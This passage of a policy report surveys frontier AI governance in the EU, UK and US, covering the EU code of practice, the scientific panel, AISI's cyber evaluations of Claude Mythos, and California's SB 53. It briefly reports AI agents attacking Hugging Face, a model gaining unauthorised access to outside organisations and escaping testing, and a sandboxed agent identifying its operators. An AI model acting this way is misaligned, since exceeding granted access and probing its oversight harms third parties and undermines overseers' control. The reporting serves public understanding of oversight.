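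The consultants who helped run the process also had links to the industry. Wavestone, the lead contractor, won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office, and another contractor, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. The contractors' work reportedly included organising meetings and summarising comments. That is less serious than drafting commitments, but summarising a thousand people's comments can affect which ones the drafters notice.

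The Commission did not reply to the two groups before they published their findings. Elsewhere it called the process inclusive and transparent, and it had mentioned the developers' workshop when it released the first draft. But disclosing the workshop does not answer the complaint that others could not attend it or read the minutes. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

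Companies complained of the opposite problem. Google thought other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft argued in their papers that the requirements went beyond the Act's scope. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, as Euronews (2025) reported.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later found the finished code an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission stresses that the code is voluntary.

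The companies have a reasonable legal case on outside testing. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, and one of its recitals mentions independent external testing only as an option, whereas the code makes it the normal practice. The drafters could answer that companies cannot reach the state of the art by evaluating their own models, and that a company with a better method may leave the code and defend it to the AI Office. Both complaints could also be partly right, since the developers had the best access to the drafters and still got commitments they considered too strict.

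### The scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel, unlike the UN's, helps enforce a law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or its partners in the European Economic Area, and no country may have more than three. The Commission appointed the first 60 members in June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the panel.

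Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant facts about close family. These rules are stricter than those of the UN panel, which has members from large technology companies. As a result, the EU panel has no current employee of a frontier developer to explain how such a company works. The ban covers only members' own jobs and contracts, so someone whose research institute takes money from a developer could presumably serve after declaring it.

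Many of the panel's members also come from the same circles, which could weaken it. The European Commission lists Bengio, Anderljung and Matthias Samwald as members, and all three helped write the safety chapter. Three other members work at a single Cambridge research centre and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. People who drafted the commitments know what they meant by them, but may be slower to notice one that does not work. The three drafters cannot outvote the other 57 members, but some of those members may share their assumptions, creating the monoculture that Ahmed and colleagues warned about.

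The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. An alert goes through four steps:

1. Members prepare the alert, on their own initiative if they wish, and at least 31 of the 60 must vote for it.
2. The panel sends the alert, with its reasons, to the AI Office through a secure system.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it.
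4. The AI Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board and uses its powers, for example by demanding documents or testing the model. Three experts then advise the Commission on the measures.

The panel can thus make the AI Office consider a danger but cannot make it act. It also has no direct right to a company's documents. A third of its members can back a request for them, which the AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The AI Office must give reasons for a refusal, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closed an alert. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they are apparently not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

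The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, runs the panel's secretariat together with the AI Office. It also brought together the outside experts on compute thresholds. The secretariat checks for conflicts of interest, handles requests from national authorities, and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. This arrangement gives the panel practical help and scientific staff, but it also gives the Commission a say in how its independent advisers work. At least one panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

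### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those discussions are not enough.

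In a letter, researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for systems such as those that screen job applicants now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

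The delay left the duties for frontier models in place. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still being negotiated, explains that the proposed delay depended on whether technical standards were ready and did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The code's drafters had also missed their deadline, but they gave companies guidance on frontier models before enforcement began.

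Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the team implementing the whole Act to 200. They cited AISI as a model because it paid technical staff well above normal government rates and recruited people from the leading companies, even though it had no regulation to enforce. Lawfare cites a later report by Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

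### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal discussions.

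The harder cases involve the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent the requests. If so, the panel influenced the case through ordinary advice rather than a qualified alert, since no such alert has become public. But the August requests already covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects that Virkkunen named in October.

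Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and applies only to models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Under the official's reading, a company could be free to run a dangerous test and become liable only if the test goes wrong.

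OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the code, promising to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to use sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems. But the code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it. If a court agreed with the lawyers, it could decide a case on the old complaint that the experts went beyond the law, and the parts of the code on testing before release would depend largely on the companies' goodwill.

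On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would get around the exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

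## The UK's government research institute

The UK has no frontier AI law to enforce, so British officials could not open a case like the one the European Commission is preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic. The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers test frontier models and brief ministers.

### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute under the name AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit ended. It grew out of a taskforce that had spent four months building a team able to evaluate the risks of frontier models, the first in a G7 government according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says the state wanted to do this work itself because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive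 knowledge that only governments have, and because officials cannot regulate AI well until they understand it better.

Sunak's government wanted the institute to study everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave it its present name and a narrower remit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. The government told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which named bias among the institute's subjects, although the researchers may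 have concentrated on security from the start.

AISI is well funded for a body of its kind, with an annual budget of roughly $80 million. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget at about eight times the $10 million received by its American counterpart, CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). The latest British Budget added £500 million, but AISI must share it with cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

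When AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Few researchers elsewhere have had such direct access to a head of government. Leung had also helped lead the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

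### Access by agreement

AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other ‘middle powers’ on AI security, minister says* (2026). The companies can decline to be evaluated. In 2024, the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what companies had agreed at Bletchley. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused.

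Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The government replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (statement reproduced in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*), but ministers can learn little about Anthropic's model from a test of OpenAI's.

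### Research on people as well as models

Most of the tests the AI Security Institute describes are technical. For example, it compares models' ability to plan laboratory work with that of PhD-level scientists, and checks whether models could copy themselves to other computers. In one experiment, its researchers put an open-source agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite their precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

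AISI also studies how people use AI, which is closer to social science. Its researchers examined 177,000 tools, the software that AI agents use to take actions, to find out what agents are used for and develop a way to monitor it. The criminal misuse team works with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes, so it needs to understand offenders as well as models.

The institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic and Amazon are among the backers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so a company whose models AISI tests also supports research that AISI leads. The fund's stated aims are mainly technical. Scholars who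 study which institutions should control AI, or who should bear the cost of accidents, seem to play a much smaller part in AISI's work, although ministers have to decide those questions too.

### Testing Claude Mythos

In April 2026, an AISI evaluation reached ministers, regulators and businesses within about two weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general release because of its ability to find software flaws. The company gave AISI early access, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

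The researchers first gave Mythos Preview "capture the flag" challenges, in which it had to break into a system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each challenge tests a specific skill, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The researchers estimate it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

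The model could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the researchers did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI cautioned that the researchers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the simulated systems, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

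On 15 April, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. The Record reports that they cited AISI's evaluation. The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed AISI's finding on to operators of essential services. It called Mythos Preview "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses, and then called this "a clear escalation". AISI's own phrase, "a step up", was stronger than the first description and weaker than the second.

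Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We've taken action based on our findings." The ministers' letter, at least, fits what Weiss called instrumental use. But Anthropic's own announcement had also alarmed officials in the UK and the US, and this caused some of the response. On 12 April, CNA's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* described urgent talks between the Bank of England, the Treasury, the financial regulator and the government's cyber security agency. The US Treasury secretary had already called in the heads of large banks. The British government would probably have done something even without AISI.

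AISI's main contribution was to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which the company had a commercial interest in exaggerating. Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. AISI's results support a middle position, that Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessors but nobody had shown it could defeat a good defence.

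The results soon went out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The government responded with advice to potential victims. Ministers could urge companies to update their software, but no frontier AI law allowed them to make Anthropic change the model or delay a release.

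### The letter to Andy Burnham

AISI's two directors gave the prime minister a much broader warning in November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. They said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

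Their main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They were firmer that safety techniques had significant limitations, and said there was "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The claim about safety techniques describes current evidence, so other researchers can check it more easily than the forecast about capabilities, and it gives a reason for caution even if that forecast is wrong.

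AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster. These figures show rapid progress in hacking but are only indirect evidence about whether AI can design better AI.

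Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He read out the directors' conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain", but also told them, "We're at the tipping point." The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) repeated the tipping point claim without mentioning the directors' uncertainty.

He called for international agreement on four guardrails:

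- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while the UK holds the presidency in 2027. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.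 This brings its researchers closer to the role of the outside experts who drafted the EU's code, although the G20 has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office to enforce what they write.

### What moved the prime minister?

The letter was one of several influences on Burnham that month, and it came late. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). By September he had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. On 18 November, the Commons business committee called for evidence on a global AI convention during the G20 presidency. The following week, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) forced some services offline. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Amodei and Google DeepMind's Hassabis on 28 November, and the letter is dated the next day.

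The cyberattack best explains the domestic measures. Burnham ordered an investigation, an expert review at the DWP and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He said AI had helped the attackers, though nobody has established who they were. He also said the national cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

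The warning about self-improving AI came at least partly from AISI, since Burnham quoted its letter. But Amodei had published the same warning in September and spoke to Burnham the day before the letter's date. Burnham credited both AISI and the company heads with convincing him that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement.

The guardrails on openness and independent checks resemble proposals that Amodei and the business committee had already made. The G20 plan also resembles earlier work by that committee. Burnham's office probably did not devise a Cabinet committee and a year of diplomacy overnight in response to a four-page letter, although AISI's earlier conversations with the prime minister may have contributed to both.

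Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on the day of the hearing, which suggests that he also wanted its authority to support decisions he had largely made. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted by The Week, thought Downing Street felt it needed to show it had "a grip on the issue". Weiss would call this symbolic use, but the letter may also have changed Burnham's mind. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted by The Week, thinks the DWP attack and the letter were both needed to make him take AI seriously.

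### The international network

AISI already shares its methods with similar bodies abroad. In 2023 the UK agreed to collaborate on safety testing with the American institute and the government of Singapore. A larger network, which does not include China, followed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

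In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that members exchange knowledge and work towards internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The new name drops the word "safety", as AISI's did in February 2025.

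The Mythos evaluation made other governments more interested in AISI's methods. In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the UK would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and promised to use the network's July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models. Common methods would help governments compare results and avoid repeating one another's tests. But the network's stated purpose is scientific, and its members have not committed through it to accept one another's results or act on them. Even if two institutes agreed that a model was dangerous, each government would need its own legal power to restrict it.

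### The missing AI bill

The Labour Party promised such a power before it won the 2024 election. Its manifesto proposed binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes press reports of a bill that would have turned companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and made AISI an arm's-length body, further from ministers' control. The government had not introduced the bill by December 2025, a delay criticised in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

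Ministers have not ruled out a law. Narayan (2026) told the business committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The government does promise to pass a bill on cyber security and resilience, but like the April letter, it mostly concerns those who might be attacked. It would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

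In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. Ludlam and colleagues object that a single body might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and law.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a different arrangement in November, in which ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the regulator could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI makes sense because companies would probably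 show less to researchers who could also punish them.

The committee struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI, which answers to ministers. In September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and wrote that this was not how Parliament expected public institutions to behave (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI gave evidence in October. Ministers can talk to AISI's staff whenever they like, but MPs who want to know whether ministers are following its advice have to rely on what it publishes or agrees to tell them.

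Outside researchers have also criticised the lack of legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", according to a House of Lords speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026).

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended the government on 6 December. He told the BBC that no single country could legislate for models developed in the United States and China, and that the UK could lose access to frontier models if it forced companies to accept independent tests. He said that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no regulation (reported in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

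A company could respond to a strict British law by releasing its models elsewhere, but doing without a law has not secured access either. Anthropic bypassed AISI when no law compelled it to cooperate, and in June the US government cut British customers off from Fable 5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's code, even though the law behind it allows large fines. Their signatures weaken the claim that regulation drives frontier developers away, although they might not accept as much from the UK, which is a much smaller market.

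The international agreement that Burnham prefers would also take time. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit, and the business committee wants ministers to introduce domestic safeguards while they negotiate. If AISI's doubling time of five months holds, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete by itself will grow more than fivefold in the year before the summit. The agreement also needs American support, and in September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

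## Expert commissions, state laws and federal policy in the United States

The United States, like the UK, has no national law on frontier AI, but three states have passed their own. California passed the first in 2025, after its governor asked a group of academics for advice, and New York and Illinois followed. Most federal policy has come from the president, and federal officials have relied more on AI companies and the government's own testers.

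### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training such a model. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked that developers complied, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. If a model killed people or damaged property, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

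Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it selected models by cost and computing power, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would have applied to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he was willing to have the state act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

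That condition is hard to meet for dangers that have not happened yet. A governor who has just vetoed a safety bill also has a political reason to ask for more research, because the request shows concern without committing him to anything. But Newsom probably found it harder to veto the next bill once his own experts had recommended safeguards.

### The California report

Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and issued the final version in June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The draft's reviewers held different views of the danger. They included Anderljung and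 Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, who had warned against drastic measures.

The report neither supported nor opposed any bill. It dealt with the shortage of evidence partly by accepting more kinds, including historical comparisons, simulations and theoretical predictions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

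Their historical cases include tobacco companies, which suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies, which knew about the risks of climate change before the public did. They concluded that governments should "trust but verify", using what companies know but having someone independent check it. They used seat belts to argue that safety rules need not ruin an industry. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, the US government made belts compulsory in new cars in 1968, and cars remained affordable.

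Some people who commented on the draft thought the comparisons to tobacco and oil companies were unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. Others pointed out that the cases were mostly policy successes. Both objections have some merit. The tobacco case shows that companies sometimes hide what they know, but not how often they do, and a set of successes is weak evidence about when regulation fails.

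The report drew more direct evidence from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, had also led the index, so the two were not independent.

Faced with the evidence dilemma, Bommasani and colleagues favoured measures that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reports.

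### What SB 53 kept

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It states that the working group "has recommended sound principles", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators seldom credit research so openly. The law kept the report's main subjects but not everything the report wanted:

| Recommendation | SB 53 as enacted | Outcome |
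|---|---|---|
| **Transparency:** developers publish information on training data, safety, security, testing and how people use their models | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments for each new model; the law does not require information on data sources or actual use | Passed in part |
| **Whistleblowers:** the law could protect people who report dangers even if no law has been broken, and perhaps contractors too | Staff who work on safety risks can report a serious danger or a breach of the law; contractors are not covered | Passed, but for fewer people |
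| **Incident reports:** developers must report, and users may | Both can report to the state's emergency office, but the definition of an incident is narrow | Passed |
| **Third-party assessment:** independent experts examine models, with legal protection for doing so | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators; the law requires no audit and does not protect the evaluators | Mostly fell away |

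Earlier versions of SB 53 were closer to the report. They required independent audits from 2030 and protected contractors. The committee explains that the legislature removed both provisions to address opponents' concerns. The opponents were mainly business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The legislature also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The researchers thus had more influence than the companies' representatives over which subjects the law covered, but less over how strict it was.

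The definition of an incident also became narrower. Most incidents now count only if somebody is injured or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so it could probably count only under the deception rule. The report had advised starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials. But this definition seems too narrow, since it may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

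In their report, Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against using ordinary measures of company size, because a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model. The legislature nevertheless included a revenue test in SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this caution when they asked for changes to the bill. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that it put the group's "trust but verify" approach into practice. Since both sides could quote the report to support their positions, at least some of this use was what Weiss called symbolic.

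Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that it identified models by computing power, also applies to SB 53. He may have accepted this in SB 53 because its duties are much lighter. Covering the wrong companies matters less when a law mostly requires them to publish documents.

The report's influence is easiest to see in a minor clause of SB 53, which requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely match the report's three practical tests for a threshold: determination time, measurability and external verifiability. The law uses the phrase "external verifiability" itself. This is instrumental use in Weiss's sense, although the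 department can only advise the legislature.

The report's contribution to the rest is less clear. SB 1047 already had whistleblower protection and outside audits, and Wiener introduced SB 53 five months before the final report. The biggest change between the two bills was the move from requiring safety measures to requiring disclosure. The report recommended disclosure, but Anthropic also preferred disclosure to what it called "prescriptive technical mandates", and said that it and many other frontier companies already did most of what the bill required. The law does add fines for large developers that break their own published frameworks, though a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

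### New York and Illinois

California and New York influenced each other. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act before SB 53 became law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring that bill. In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

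New York's bill was tougher at that stage. It protected contractors and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that takes effect in January 2027 caps fines for a first violation at $1 million, the same as California's, according to The Paypers. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and has opened a register of large frontier developers.

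Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the main provision that California had dropped from SB 53. The audits start in 2028, two years earlier than they would have under the first versions of SB 53. The idea may not have come from the California report, which mentions that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual audits.

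An audit requirement also needs competent auditors. Commenters on the California report had warned that outside evaluation was immature and had no agreed standards. In October 2026, California adopted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). California may therefore have a way to approve auditors before it has a law requiring frontier developers to hire them.

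The model also has some Republican support. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill with similar duties for AI companies, including public safety protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier this year but plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

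### Federal testing

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. This gave federal researchers information they could not otherwise have demanded. But a president can revoke an executive order at will, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

The revocation also weakened part of Newsom's argument. In his veto message, he had cited the US AI Safety Institute as an example of the evidence-based work he preferred to SB 1047. The institute continued as CAISI, with a narrower focus on national security, but developers were no longer under an order to report their test results to the government.

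Like AISI in the UK, CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had begun signing them to test whether models could endanger cybersecurity and critical infrastructure or help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. This gives government scientists a clear role but offers less to researchers who study discrimination, jobs or how people use AI, because those subjects do not fit easily into a national security test.

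Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April led the administration to consider a much stronger policy. The National Law Review describes reports of a plan to require developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines.

The order Trump signed in early June made the reviews voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). It asks some companies to give the government 30 days to examine a frontier model before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Because its process for testing hacking skills is classified, the order allows research inside government but very little outside it. University researchers cannot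 repeat the tests or check whether they measure the right thing. Companies also decide whether to submit a model, although the government's use of export controls against Anthropic less than two weeks after the order may have made them less willing to refuse.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Companies had the largest role in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The six signatories promised monitoring and audits, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies will therefore write the standards they must follow. Outside experts can take part as auditors or evaluators, but each company chooses its own.

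Crowell & Moring compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. It adds that regular meetings between competitors could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law requiring the companies to follow specific standards would reduce the antitrust risk, but the accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time".

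The signatories already disagree about what the accord is for. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

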